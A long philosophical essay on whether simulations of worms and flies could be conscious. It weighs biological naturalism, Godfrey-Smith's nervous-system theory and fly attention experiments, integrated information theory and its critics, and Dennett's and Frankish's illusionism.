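Seth considers the reply that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. He answers that this assumes computation is enough for experience, which is the point in dispute. He is right, but the storm comparison on its own also assumes something in dispute, that experience is like wetness. Chalmers supports his side with thought experiments about replacing neurons, and his opponents need something equally specific about brains.

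The company Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly that it said ran on a copy of a real fly's connectome, and it believed that a perfect simulation of a human brain would be conscious. According to Wright, in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*, Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, said in 2026 that it was "a category error" to infer experience from the simulation of a conscious system. This warning is sound, since a simulation of a conscious thing need not be conscious. But people who follow Chalmers also hold that organisation determines experience, and Wright reports no argument from Friston against that premise.

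### Seth's biological naturalism

Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Part of his case is that brains lack the division between software and hardware found in ordinary computers. Engineers deliberately separate the two so that the same program gives the same result on different machines. He takes one example from the philosopher Rosa Cao. The signalling molecule nitric oxide passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. In another example, some neurons seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, so the same spike would both signal to other cells and help maintain the neuron itself.

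Seth also argues from energy use. A digital computer has to keep correcting errors so that every 1 remains a 1, which takes a lot of energy, while brains use very little. If brains compute at all, Seth suggests, they probably do so in a way that can't be separated from the tissue. Some researchers call this mortal computation because it dies with its hardware. A digital computer could still simulate such a process, but it would carry out different computations, and Seth says it is unclear whether that would matter. He thinks these points give reason to doubt that computers could have experiences, but do not rule it out.

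The positive part begins with a theory called predictive processing. According to this theory, the brain predicts the sensory signals it should be receiving, compares its predictions with the signals that arrive, and revises them to reduce the error. Perception, on this theory, is the brain's best guess about what caused the signals. The brain can also reduce the error by acting to make the signals match its predictions.

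Some of the signals come from inside the body, and the brain predicts these mainly to keep the body regulated. A prediction can then work as a target, so that if blood pressure departs from the predicted level, the body adjusts it. Seth thinks this helps explain why kinds of experience differ. Vision mainly tells us what is where, and visual experience presents objects arranged in space. Emotion has more to do with regulating the body, and emotions feel good or bad. He speculates that a formless feeling of simply being alive may underlie all other experience.

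A computer program can also predict and regulate, so the argument so far does not exclude computers. Seth therefore turns to regulation within individual cells. A cell continually rebuilds its own parts and maintains the boundary between itself and its surroundings, a property that biologists call autopoiesis. A computer lacks this property, as does a car factory, which makes cars but does not make itself.

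To connect the cell with the brain, Seth uses Friston's free energy principle. An organism can survive in only a narrow range of conditions, so over time it has to avoid states that are surprising for a creature of its kind. We can measure surprise as −ln p(s), where s stands for the incoming signals and p(s) for the probability that the organism's model gives them. Signals with a probability of one half score about 0.7, and signals with a probability of one in a hundred score about 4.6. Averaged over a long period, surprise equals entropy, a measure of how widely the organism's states scatter. The organism cannot measure that directly. But there is a quantity F, the variational free energy, which depends on its signals and its model, and for which

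F ≥ −ln p(s)

always holds. If the organism keeps F low, it keeps surprise low as well. Under some simplifying assumptions, reducing F amounts to reducing prediction error, so perceiving and staying alive become parts of one process. Seth goes further and suggests that the free energy in perception and the free energy that drives metabolism are, in some physical sense, the same thing. He acknowledges that scientists still dispute what this means, and that the larger claims made for the principle are controversial.

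A simulated worm can regulate itself without being alive. A programmer can give it a number for its energy reserves and a rule that sends it towards food when the number falls. If the number reaches zero, nothing happens to the computer, which can display a dead worm as easily as a live one. A living worm that fails to regulate itself soon dies and its body breaks down, which is why Seth says that living systems have "skin in the game".

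This difference is real, but Seth's best explanation doesn't depend on it. Emotions may feel good or bad because of their role in regulation, but states of a nonliving system that regulates something might play the same role. Only the deeper link to metabolism would exclude the simulated worm, and that is the most disputed part of the theory. The link also doesn't solve the hard problem, since we can still ask why a cell's self-maintenance should feel like anything. Seth hopes that this mystery will dissolve, as the mystery of life did, once scientists learn to explain, predict and control the features of experience. Chalmers's reply to the comparison with vitalism applies to this hope too.

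Seth finds it easier to defend the claim that we can understand our own experience only by thinking of ourselves as living things than the stronger claim that experience depends on living material. He leans towards the stronger claim, but says that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether". He allows that life need not be carbon-based, and that what looks like a basic property of living matter might turn out to be a pattern of organisation at a finer scale. He does not say which living things are conscious, so his view makes *C. elegans* a candidate but gives no reason to think that the worm feels a touch.

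### Godfrey-Smith's theory of nervous systems

Godfrey-Smith makes a narrower claim than Seth, about nervous systems rather than life in general. In his theory, evolution gives animals a point of view by equipping them with senses, the ability to act, and processing that connects the two. The theory also holds that nervous systems combine two kinds of activity. Neurons signal to particular other neurons through synapses, forming the network that a connectome records. Nervous systems also produce large-scale electrical patterns, such as the brain waves measured from the scalp. These patterns come largely from ion flows across cell membranes that are too weak to trigger a spike. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that the combination of the two kinds of activity is central to felt experience.

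He supports this partly by describing what experience is like. At any moment, a person has a single overall experience in which something is at the centre of attention, other things are in the background, and mood and tiredness affect the whole experience. He argues that a brain state consisting of a widespread pattern would naturally have this character, because what the animal sees would alter the same pattern that touch, posture and energy level alter.

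Godfrey-Smith applies the same standard to a rival proposal from Block, who has suggested that consciousness might depend on the way neurons alternate between electrical and chemical signals. Godfrey-Smith replies that this alternation may just be a good design for a nervous system, since electrical connections are fast and chemical synapses are easier to modify through learning. He doesn't see how it would help explain experience, whereas widespread patterns at least resemble experience in their structure.

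The rest of Godfrey-Smith's evidence is physiological. In people, synchronised oscillations appear to help integrate sensory information, and they play roles in attention, sleep and anaesthesia. If they occurred only in large brains with a cortex, the theory would have little bearing on flies. He therefore relies on fruit fly research from Bruno van Swinderen's laboratory.

### Brain rhythms in attentive flies

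In a 2003 study, van Swinderen and Greenspan moved a shape through a fly's field of view and recorded the electrical response of its brain. As Godfrey-Smith describes it, they found a fast response of 20 to 30 hertz (the beta range) and a slower wave. Reward altered only the fast response, and only the fast response fell sharply in a sleep-like state. The fast response depended on the object's shape and not on how the object and its background were lit, while the reverse was true of the slow wave. The fast response therefore seemed to reflect whether the object mattered to the fly, rather than simply the light reaching its eye.

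In the later study, *Oscillations in the central brain of Drosophila are phase locked to attended visual features*, Grabowska, Jeans and colleagues (2020) tested whether the rhythm follows the particular object that a fly attends to. They recorded from the central complex, which is involved in visual navigation and decisions, and measured local field potentials, the combined electrical activity of many cells near an electrode. Each object on the fly's display flickered at a different rate, and the brain's response to a flicker repeats at the same rate, so the response to each object could be identified in the recording. An earlier study, *Competing visual flicker reveals attention-like rivalry in the fly brain*, had borrowed this technique from research on human attention.

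In one experiment, flies saw a large object and a small one. Flies usually prefer the larger, and in the control condition their brain activity matched its flicker more closely. The researchers then used light to activate a reward circuit in the flies' brains, so that the flies came to associate the smaller object with reward. After this, the flies were more likely to attend to the small object when both were in view.

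The beta rhythm also grew stronger with attention and locked onto the flicker of the attended object, keeping consistent timing with it even though the flicker was slower. When reward made the small object more interesting, the rhythm locked onto that object's flicker instead of the large one's, so it was not following size alone.

There is also evidence that electrical activity in the fly brain is coordinated over long distances. *Long-term multichannel recordings in Drosophila flies reveal altered predictive processing during sleep compared with wake* describes recordings from 16 places between the retina and the central brain in tethered flies walking on an air-supported ball. Activity was synchronised from the central brain out to the optic lobe before the researchers showed the flies anything.

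These are good reasons to think that flies have selective attention and that a brain-wide rhythm accompanies it, but attention is one of Chalmers's easy problems. *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals*, a review covering many species, takes the stronger response to attended objects as a hint that the fly experienced them, but warns that the 20 to 30 hertz activity may reflect automatic sorting of stimuli into things to approach and things to avoid. In *Balancing Prediction and Surprise*, Van De Poll and van Swinderen interpret the rhythm as part of a mechanism for detecting new things and then attending to them, which would be useful to a fly whether or not it felt anything.

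The word "reward" can also overstate what the experiment found. *Entschlüsselung von neuronalen Mechanismen der Steuerung von Aufmerksamkeit im zentralen Nervensystem*, a project summary from the German research funder DFG, describes the same circuit as involved in arousal and aggression. Activating it might have made the small object pleasant, or only hard to ignore. The researchers intervened on the circuit but only measured the rhythm, so the result doesn't show whether the rhythm helps direct attention or just accompanies it.

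Block pointed out that electric lights and other devices expose human brains to flicker at many frequencies. If large-scale rhythms matter so much to experience, the flicker ought to affect it in obvious ways. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and does not answer it.

### A living fly and its simulation

If Godfrey-Smith is right, a fly could have experience while a very accurate simulation of it had none. The fly has senses, acts on what it perceives, and has both the synaptic network and the large-scale rhythms. A program on an ordinary computer can represent all of these, but he says they must be "realized in the artificial system, not just modeled".

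Suppose a program calculates the field potential in the central complex of a virtual fly and finds a 25 hertz rhythm locked to a flickering bar. The rhythm is a series of numbers in memory. An electrode next to the processor would pick up the computer's electrical activity, which need not have any such rhythm. If the machine took an hour to simulate one second, each cycle of the virtual rhythm would take 144 seconds of real time.

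On Chalmers's view, evidence that flies feel something is also evidence that a faithful simulation of a fly does, because the two have the same organisation. If Godfrey-Smith is right, biologists could become almost certain that living flies have experience without giving us any more reason to think that simulated flies do.

The worm is a harder case for him because he says he does not know whether nematodes have large-scale patterns of this kind. An animal doesn't need a big brain to have them, since he reports them in *Hydra*, a relative of jellyfish with at most a few thousand neurons. But if *C. elegans* lacks them, his theory gives no more reason to attribute experience to the living worm than to its simulation.

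### Simulating the electrical fields

A programmer could respond by adding the missing electric fields to the simulation. The new program would calculate the currents around each neuron, combine them into a field, and let that field affect when the simulated neurons fire. In a passage that Godfrey-Smith quotes, Chalmers says that a perfect simulation will include any physical process in the brain that affects how the brain functions. Fields that affect neurons are part of the brain's functional organisation, so a program that leaves them out is not a faithful copy.

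Seth would answer that a digital computer can only approximate a continuously varying field. Chalmers's point about noisy neurons seems to overcome this objection if the approximation's error is no larger than the brain's own variation. Godfrey-Smith's requirement is stronger, because he would reject even an excellent approximation if nothing in the machine physically resembled the brain's large-scale activity.

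Godfrey-Smith's explanation of why widespread patterns of activity matter makes it hard to justify excluding programs. He says these patterns suit experience because sight, touch, mood and energy level all affect one state. A program can have a state like that too, such as a set of numbers that every simulated sense alters and every simulated neuron responds to. If the patterns matter because of this structure, the program seems to have what matters. To exclude it, Godfrey-Smith has to say that the structure counts only when a physically unified pattern carries it. That may be true, but the fly experiments don't test it, because in a fly the structure and the physical pattern always occur together.

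The reply does not show that the simulated fly feels anything, either. Someone who already thinks that simulating experience does not produce it, just as simulating rain does not produce rain, will think the extra equations only make the simulation more detailed.

### Building the fields into hardware

An engineer could instead build a machine that physically produces the electrical patterns. Ordinary processors have electric fields, but engineers design the processors so that stray fields do not disturb the computation. The new machine would need targeted connections like synapses, as well as components that generate a shared pattern of activity and respond to it. Godfrey-Smith thinks we may well be able to build something like this, and says it might not have to be alive or be made of the same materials as a fly.

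Some existing hardware is a small step in this direction. Seth describes neuromorphic chips, which borrow features of nervous systems. Some communicate in spikes, and others use continuously varying quantities in place of 1s and 0s. He also recalls experiments in which Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design circuits on reconfigurable chips. Some of the resulting circuits depended on where their components were relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on room temperature, and Thompson tried to remove this dependence by evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures. Without anyone planning it, the circuits' behavior was not fully separable from their physical details.

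A virtual fly controlled by such hardware would be more than a simulation in Searle's sense, because the machine would duplicate some of the physical causes that operate in a fly. Searle could accept that the system had experience if it had the right causal powers. Seth, on his stronger view, probably would not unless the machine also maintained and rebuilt itself. He says a robot might have to regulate its own energy and keep its structure intact, which would be real regulation, but it still would not produce its own parts as a cell does.

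Godfrey-Smith's view is the easiest of the three for an engineer to work with, but he has not said how similar the patterns must be. A chip might reproduce the frequency of a fly's rhythm and its locking to attended objects, but use electrons in metal instead of ions moving across membranes. To decide whether that is similar enough, we would need to know which physical features of the rhythm matter for experience, and recordings from flies can show only which features accompany attention.

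## The view that the computer's physical causal structure decides

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, gives a much more definite test than Godfrey-Smith's for whether a machine could have experience. On this theory, experience depends on how far the physical parts of a system affect one another as a single whole. The theory implies that a silicon worm with the right causal structure could have the living worm's experience, but that a perfect simulation of the worm on a laptop would have nothing like it.

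### From experience to physical requirements

Tononi starts with experience, whereas most theories of consciousness start with the brain or behaviour. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) take it as given that experience exists and list five properties that they think every experience has. Suppose a woman wakes up in a bedroom. Her experience exists for her (intrinsicality). It is this particular experience (information). It is a single whole, because she doesn't see the left side of the room separately from the right (integration). It has definite limits, because it includes the view in front of her but not the wall behind her head (exclusion). It has a structure, in which her body is on the bed and the bed is in the room (composition).

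The theory turns each property into a requirement on the physical system that has the experience. The system must affect itself, and its present state must specify a particular past and future state. It must do this as a whole that can't be divided into independent parts. It must consist of a definite set of units, and groups of those units must have overlapping causal roles of their own. Albantakis and colleagues describe this step as an inference to a good explanation, so it is not a proof. Someone could agree that every experience is unified and still doubt that its physical causes must be unified in the same way.

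The theory then identifies the experience with the system's causal structure. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes this as approaching the hard problem backwards, from experience to mechanism. Chalmers could still ask why a causal structure should feel like anything. The theory's answer is that the two are identical, which we could accept only if the theory did well enough in other ways.

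### Measuring integration in a small network

Imagine two units, A and B, each either on or off. At every step, each unit copies the state the other had at the previous step. If A is on and B is off, A will certainly be off and B on at the next step.

To find out whether the pair works as a whole, we cut the connection from B to A and feed A random noise instead. B still copies A, but A's next state is now a coin toss, so the probability of the correct next state falls from 1 to 0.5. We can measure the loss as

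p log₂(p / p_cut) = 1 × log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit

where p is the probability in the intact system and p_cut is the probability after the cut. The full calculation also considers past states, tries every way of dividing the system, and uses the division that makes the least difference. The result is the system's integrated information, φs (φ is the Greek letter phi).

Now suppose B has no connection to A, so that B copies A but A takes its state from outside. Cutting a connection that doesn't exist changes nothing, so φs is zero. It is also zero for any network in which signals only travel forwards, so a system needs feedback to have integrated information as a whole.

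A larger network contains many overlapping groups of units. According to the theory, only the group with the highest φs, called a complex, has experience. In a three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, one unit scored 0.06 by itself, all three together scored 0.13, and one pair scored 0.17, so that pair is the complex.

A second quantity, Φ (capital phi), measures how much experience a complex has. It is the sum of the integrated information of all the causal roles that groups of units play within the complex, and of the overlaps between those roles. The pattern of roles and overlaps corresponds to what the experience is like.

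Some evidence from people fits the theory. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, point out that the cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but does not seem to be essential for consciousness. Its circuits are mostly separate modules with little feedback between them. When researchers apply magnetic pulses to people's brains, the response is varied and widespread in conscious people, but local and much the same everywhere in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. But Barrett and colleagues note that these results fit weaker versions of the theory equally well, and arguably other theories too. The results are reason to think that integration matters in human brains, but they are much weaker evidence about computers.

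### A computer that simulates four units

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall, Tononi and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to a four-unit network and a 117-unit computer that simulates it perfectly.

In the computer that Marshall and colleagues describe, one set of units, the data registers, holds the simulated states of P, Q, R and S. Another set stores the network's rules as a program. A multiplexer, a kind of selector switch, combines the two to find the next state. A buffer holds that state until a clock lets the data registers change. The computer is slower than the network, but it goes through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

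| | The network | The computer simulating it |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates needed for each step | 1 | 8 |
| φs of the whole system | above 0 | 0 |
| Complexes | 1, containing all four units | 24 small ones |
| Φ | high for its size | 6 or less in each complex |

The clock helps explain the zero. It controls when the data registers change, but in a simple design like this one the registers don't affect the clock, so the clock is like unit A in the one-way pair.

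The researchers then simulated a different four-unit network, which followed Rule 110. The new network had a very different causal structure from the first, but the computer's complexes were as simple as before. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), the complexes in the computer's memory registers and clock would be the same whatever it was simulating. The theory therefore implies that the computer does contain tiny scraps of experience, though they have nothing to do with the network.

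Chalmers would object that the computer does have the network's organisation, because the values in its registers depend on one another in the way he requires. Integrated information theory allows us to group small units into larger ones, such as whole registers, but each larger unit must itself be integrated. Marshall and colleagues report that the computer does not reproduce the network's causal structure at these coarser scales either.

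Both sides talk about causal structure, but they mean different things by it. Chalmers asks whether a machine's states follow the right rules, however much machinery works between one state and the next. Tononi treats that machinery as part of the causal structure. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) applies the same distinction to other theories. Recurrent processing theory, for example, links consciousness to feedback, which could mean feedback in the algorithm or physical feedback in the hardware. A simulated brain could easily have feedback in its algorithm without having it in the hardware.

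The demonstration shows what integrated information theory implies, so someone can accept every number in the table and still reject the theory. It also uses a model of a computer rather than a real chip. Marshall and colleagues argue that the result would hold for a conventional computer of any size, because it would still have the features that break it into small complexes.

### A worm on a laptop and a worm in hardware

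When a laptop runs the *C. elegans* connectome, the worm's neurons are only numbers in memory. The parts that physically interact are transistors in the memory and processor, which are connected the same way when the laptop plays a film. If the result for the 117-unit computer also applies to a laptop, nothing in the laptop has the worm's causal structure. Simulating ion channels or electric fields as well would not change that.

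In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch had already compared a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space-time around the computer. Searle made a similar point about simulated rain, but Tononi and Koch also specify the property they think a simulated brain lacks and offer a way to calculate it.

Nobody has done that calculation for a living worm. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways to divide 302 neurons into two groups, and the theory requires more than searching through those. Barrett and colleagues identify a deeper problem, which is that Φ has no definite value in the usual models of brain activity. The formula needs the probability of each next state given only the present state, but in those models the next state also depends on earlier states. They say that nobody has ever computed Φ for a real physical system, including computers. For now, the case for treating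 the worm and the laptop differently rests on general features of their design, such as feedback and bottlenecks, not on measurements.

An engineer could instead build 302 components that act on one another directly, with the same connections as the worm's neurons. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its causal structure were similar enough to a natural brain's.

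But copying the connections between components may not be enough, because on integrated information theory the causal structure inside each component also matters. If each of the 302 chips were a tiny conventional computer that calculated the voltage of one neuron, the chips would be connected like the worm's neurons, but each chip might break up into small complexes and so not count as a single unit. Chalmers thinks the silicon worm would feel whatever the living worm felt, whichever chips the surgeon used, but on integrated information theory, whether it did could depend on the choice of chip.

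The same uncertainty applies to neuromorphic computers. Marshall and colleagues propose to analyse a model of such a computer while it simulates another system. They say it might have hardly any causal structure of its own, a rich structure unrelated to the simulated system, or a rich structure that matches that system.

### Whether the theory supports substrate independence

Collins (2018) suggests in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* that an accurate emulation of an insect brain may well have some form of consciousness. In support, he says that integrated information theory lends credence to substrate independence, which he defines as the idea that systems with equivalent information processing have the same experiences, whatever they are made of.

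Collins is right that the theory does not require living cells. But his definition combines two claims, that the material doesn't matter and that equivalent information processing is enough. The theory supports the first claim but contradicts the second. Under the theory, the 117-unit computer and the four-unit network differ in experience even though they process information in equivalent ways.

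This mistake is easy to make because "information" has a different meaning in Tononi's theory than in everyday computing. In everyday computing, two machines process the same information if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, or perhaps if they follow the same steps. In Tononi's theory, information refers to how a system's present state constrains its own past and future states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* says that the theory requires physical integration, not merely functional integration.

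The theory might support Collins if the virtual insect ran on neuromorphic silicon, which he gives as an example of a different substrate, but not if it ran on one of the conventional supercomputers he also considers.

### Anaesthetised flies

Leung, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal*, tried to estimate integrated information in real fruit flies. They used recordings from 13 flies, taken both awake and under the anaesthetic isoflurane. A row of electrodes provided 15 channels, from the centre of each fly's brain to its edge.

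The researchers classed each channel as on when its voltage was above its median and off when it was below. They worked out how the state of a group of channels predicted its state four milliseconds later. Because the number of ways to divide a group rises very fast with the number of channels, they analysed only four channels at a time, but covered all 1,365 possible sets of four.

Φ fell significantly under anaesthesia in 12 of the 13 flies. The researchers also examined the whole set of φ values for the different groups of channels, which they called the integrated information structure. Within a single fly, this structure distinguished waking from anaesthesia more accurately than Φ did, but it was no more accurate than Φ when they tested the method on a fly they had not used to develop it.

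The results suggest that there is feedback throughout the fly's brain, even near the edge, where many researchers expected signals to travel mostly one way. They are weaker evidence about experience, because anaesthesia changes a great deal in a brain. Also, φ values for single channels distinguished the two states about as well as Φ did, so the result may not depend on integration across the brain. Leung and colleagues accept that their study cannot confirm or refute the theory, partly because nobody knows whether flies are conscious.

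They also observed the fly's brain without intervening in it, whereas the theory defines Φ by what each part would do if someone set its state. Each channel combined the activity of many neurons. Barrett and colleagues would call the resulting figure a proxy for Φ rather than an approximation, because nobody can say how far it is from the true value.

A very accurate virtual fly would produce simulated voltages that matched those of a living fly. If we applied the same analysis to them, we would get the same value of Φ, and it would fall when we simulated the anaesthetic. But according to the theory, any experience the computer had would depend on its transistors, so we could not infer anything about that experience from this value.

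### The unfolding argument

Critics have argued against the theory by pointing out that systems with different causal structures can behave the same way. Doerig and colleagues' unfolding argument starts from the fact that a network without feedback can reproduce the behaviour of a network with feedback. Hanson and Walker, in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020), explain that the network without feedback has a Φ of zero even if the one with feedback has a positive Φ.

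We could unfold a worm's nervous system by making a copy of all 302 neurons for each moment of time. Each copy would receive the worm's current sensory input and the state of the copy before it. Matching ten minutes of behaviour in steps of a millisecond would require 600,000 copies, or about 181 million neurons. The unfolded worm would back away from every touch just as the original did, but its Φ would be zero because no signal would ever return to an earlier copy.

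A person's brain could in principle be unfolded in the same way, and the unfolded system would report the same experiences as the person. Scientists find out whether people are conscious largely from what those people say and do. If the two systems always say and do the same things, no experiment that relies on such evidence could show that only one of them is conscious. Hanson and Walker published a version of this argument in 2021 and called it a concrete refutation of the theory.

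*What we are is more than what we do* answers that consciousness is a matter of "being" and not of "doing", so matching behaviour is not enough to determine who has it. This answer is consistent, but it doesn't tell us how to test the theory. Marshall and colleagues propose testing it on healthy adults, who we can be sure are conscious, and then extending it to animals and machines.

That approach is sensible, and it doesn't require us to trust an unfolded brain's reports. But in human brains, changes in causal structure usually come with changes in function, so experiments on people may support the theory without showing that structure, rather than function, is what matters. To separate the two, we would need systems that differ only in structure, and reports cannot help in those cases.

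This difficulty may not favour theories based on function. Hoel (2025) argues in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that many of them also fail the requirement that a theory of consciousness be both falsifiable and non-trivial.

### Grids that score too high

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the theory attributes consciousness to the wrong systems. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, he noted that even a thermostat would have a small positive Φ, but his main complaint was about simple systems that score much higher. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he argued that the theory seems to imply that a simple circuit for correcting errors in data would be far more conscious than a human being if it were large enough.

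A flat grid of identical logic gates, each connected to its neighbours, raises the same problem. Its Φ grows without limit as we add gates, even if every gate is off, because on this theory a unit that could switch on still contributes to experience. Tononi sent Aaronson a 14-page reply asking him to reconsider.

Barrett and colleagues defend the theory by denying that a high Φ means a lot of consciousness in the ordinary sense. They say an inactive grid would experience only an empty space, with no objects and no sense of time passing, and that this experience would never change because the grid would stay in the same state. They concede that it is still counterintuitive for the grid to have any experience.

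The reply makes the grid less of a problem for the theory, but the theory still implies that a switched-off grid has a unified experience and that a computer running a detailed simulation of a worm does not. Tononi's supporters ask us to trust the theory over our intuitions about the grid. If we do, we should also ignore any intuition that a simulated worm obviously feels nothing, and the case against its experience then depends entirely on the theory.

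Barrett and colleagues also doubt that the theory can capture every aspect of consciousness, and give the capacity for suffering as an example. Even if someone calculated Φ for a living worm or for a chip built like one, we could not tell from it whether being touched was unpleasant.

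## The view that there is no hard problem to solve

Chalmers and Tononi disagree about whether a worm simulated on a laptop could feel anything, but both treat experience as something more than what the worm does, which Daniel Dennett thought was a mistake. In his view, if we could explain everything a creature does, including what goes on inside it, we would have nothing left to explain about its experience. A simulation that did all the same things would therefore have any experience the creature had.

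Dennett accepted that people are conscious but denied that they know what they mean by "qualia". In *Quining Qualia*, he compared the word to "élan vital", the old name for a supposed life force. He wrote that someone could use that name for DNA, but that it would be foolish because the term had become too suspect.

### A program for pain

In *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (1978; also in his collection *Brainstorms*, 1981), Dennett imagined trying to satisfy a sceptic who thinks that no computer could be in pain. He started with a program that predicts pain the way a weather program predicts hurricanes. We type in that an anvil has fallen two feet onto someone's left foot, and the program outputs that the person is hopping about and screaming. The sceptic objects that this covers only outward behaviour, so we add the effects on nerve fibres, attention, memory and heart rate.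 When he says the pain itself is missing, we add a description of how it throbs and stabs.

The sceptic still objects that nothing painful is happening in a computer that simulates pain. Dennett agreed and, like Searle after him, compared the program to a simulated storm. But he concluded only that the program describes pain, and that the sceptic should ask for a machine that does what the program describes. He therefore imagined a robot controlled by the program. The robot trembles, ducks falling objects and reports where it hurts. A light labelled "dull throb" comes on whenever the robot is in a state with the usual causes and effects of a dull, throbbing pain.

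The sceptic who objects that a light isn't a throb has already accepted a robot with titanium legs and a typewriter in place of a voice, and the light, or whatever turns it on, has every function he asked for. Dennett suggested that the sceptic wants someone to make real pain artificially, as Friedrich Wöhler made urea in 1828. Whether anyone could do so depends partly on our concept of pain, because some artificial things are real examples of their kind, such as artificial respiration, and others, such as artificial flowers, are not. Dennett thought we do connect pain with soft flesh and the danger of death, which counts against the robot. But he thought the sceptic's main worry is that he can't imagine what happens in himself happening in a robot at all.

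It isn't obvious whether a program that simulates a worm in a virtual dish does something or only describes a worm. A program that prints predictions about worms only describes them, and one that moves a robot worm does something. Dennett raised the same difficulty about a program that moved imaginary blocks around, and asked whether it was "a doer or a describer".

### Conflicting beliefs about pain

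We would need a theory of pain to build the robot, and Dennett found that the medical evidence did not fit our ordinary beliefs about it. In the 1940s some doctors mistook curare, which paralyses the muscles, for a general anaesthetic. Their patients lay still during surgery and afterwards complained that they had felt every stroke of the scalpel. So pain can occur without any pain behaviour, and a theory of what pain does has to include its effects inside the body.

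Dennett described two routes in the brain's response to injury. An older route makes pain aversive, and a newer one through the cortex lets people locate and describe it. Morphine acts mainly on the older route. Patients who take it when already in pain commonly report that the pain is as intense as before but that they no longer mind it.

Many people believe that anyone who thinks they are in pain is in pain, and that pain is always awful. The morphine patients think they are in pain, but nothing awful is happening to them, so at least one of these beliefs is false. We could deny that the patients think they are in pain, but then we would have to give up the belief that people can generally say what they think.

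Dennett concluded that our ordinary concept of pain is incoherent, so no robot or human could satisfy it. But he thought it would be outrageous to infer that nobody is ever in pain. He recommended that we stop looking for essential features of pain and count as pain whatever states scientists find normally produce its usual effects. Engineers could then, in principle, build a robot with those states.

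Dennett also thought that human pain normally results from perceptual analysis in the cortex, so it differs considerably from the pain of animals without a neocortex. A touched worm might have something like the aversion without the analysis. On his approach, whether to call that pain is partly a decision about how to use the word.

### Illusionism

In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) defends a general version of Dennett's position. Illusionism is the view that experience seems to have special properties that it lacks, namely the felt qualities that philosophers have described as simple, private, impossible to put into words and known directly. Frankish compares these qualities to psychokinesis. If someone seems to bend a spoon by thought, we can revise physics, look for a known force that would do it, or look for the trick, as illusionists do with felt qualities.

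In Frankish's version, seeing a red uniform sets off many reactions in the brain, which affect attention, mood, expectation and much else. Other processes monitor these reactions and represent the whole complicated pattern as a single inner quality of redness, though nothing in the brain has that quality. The illusion problem, which replaces the hard problem, is to explain how the brain creates this illusion and why it is so convincing.

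The philosopher Galen Strawson objects that if illusionism were true, nobody would ever have suffered. Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, answers that illusionists reject a theory about pain, not pain itself. Hippocrates similarly denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction without denying that people had seizures.

One can also believe in experience without believing in the suspect properties. In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, Schwitzgebel defines experience by examples, which include vivid emotions and dreams but not the release of growth hormone. Frankish doubts that this moderate position is stable, because he can't see what is left of a "feel" without privacy, simplicity and the rest, except the brain's tendency to represent one. Schwitzgebel's definition seems enough to establish that people have experience,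 but it helps less with the worm, whose response to touch resembles a human sensation in some ways and hormone release in others.

### The meta-problem

People say that they can't see how consciousness could be physical, or that explaining behaviour does not explain experience. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) defines the meta-problem as the task of explaining why we say and think such things. Saying something is behaviour, so some mechanism in the brain should account for it. The meta-problem is therefore one of the easy problems, even though it is about the hard problem.

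Illusionists hope to use a solution to the meta-problem, the problem of explaining why people believe in a hard problem, as an argument for their view. Suppose neuroscientists fully explained this belief without mentioning any special properties of experience. We would then hold the belief whether or not it was true. Similarly, if we could explain every UFO report without supposing that there were any UFOs, we would have little reason to believe in them. Frankish (2019) concludes that the meta-problem is simply the problem of consciousness.

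Chalmers takes this argument seriously, and has said that he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist. He replies that experience is itself one of the things we have to explain, not something we infer to explain what people say. He holds that we are directly acquainted with our experiences, so our knowledge of them does not rest on a process that could go wrong. Frankish answers that the brain has to represent an experience before anyone can think about it, remember it or mention it. Since any representation can be mistaken, he argues, direct acquaintance could not make anything we say or think about our experiences certain.

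Frankish's answer is a good reply to the claim that people cannot be wrong about what their experiences are like. It is less persuasive against the claim that people have experiences at all, since a person with a headache does not seem to infer it from evidence, as someone infers a UFO from lights in the sky. But Chalmers accepts that a zombie would say the same thing with the same conviction, so he can't use our conviction to show that illusionists are wrong. White argues in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* that solving the meta-problem won't settle the dispute, because each side can explain what people say about consciousness and we can't choose between the explanations without already taking a side. Illusionists would still have a stronger case if they could explain in detail how the illusion arises, which Frankish's 2016 article does not attempt.

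Worms don't say or believe that their experience is mysterious, so there is no such illusion to explain in their case. Illusionists disagree about what follows from this.

### Whether a worm needs a picture of itself

In 2016 Frankish suggested that there is something it is like for a creature to have its experiences if the creature represents them to itself. He imagined a creature that had phenomenal properties but did not represent them introspectively. It could not report them, remember them or respond to them emotionally, and in this sense its experiences would not be like anything for it.

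By this test, the worm's touch circuit is not enough for experience, because no part of it has to represent the worm as being in an unpleasant state. If the rest of the nervous system doesn't do so either, neither the worm nor a faithful simulation of it feels anything. A simulation would need a self-monitoring process to have experience, and the worm may not have one. A programmer could add one, but the result would no longer be a faithful simulation of a worm.

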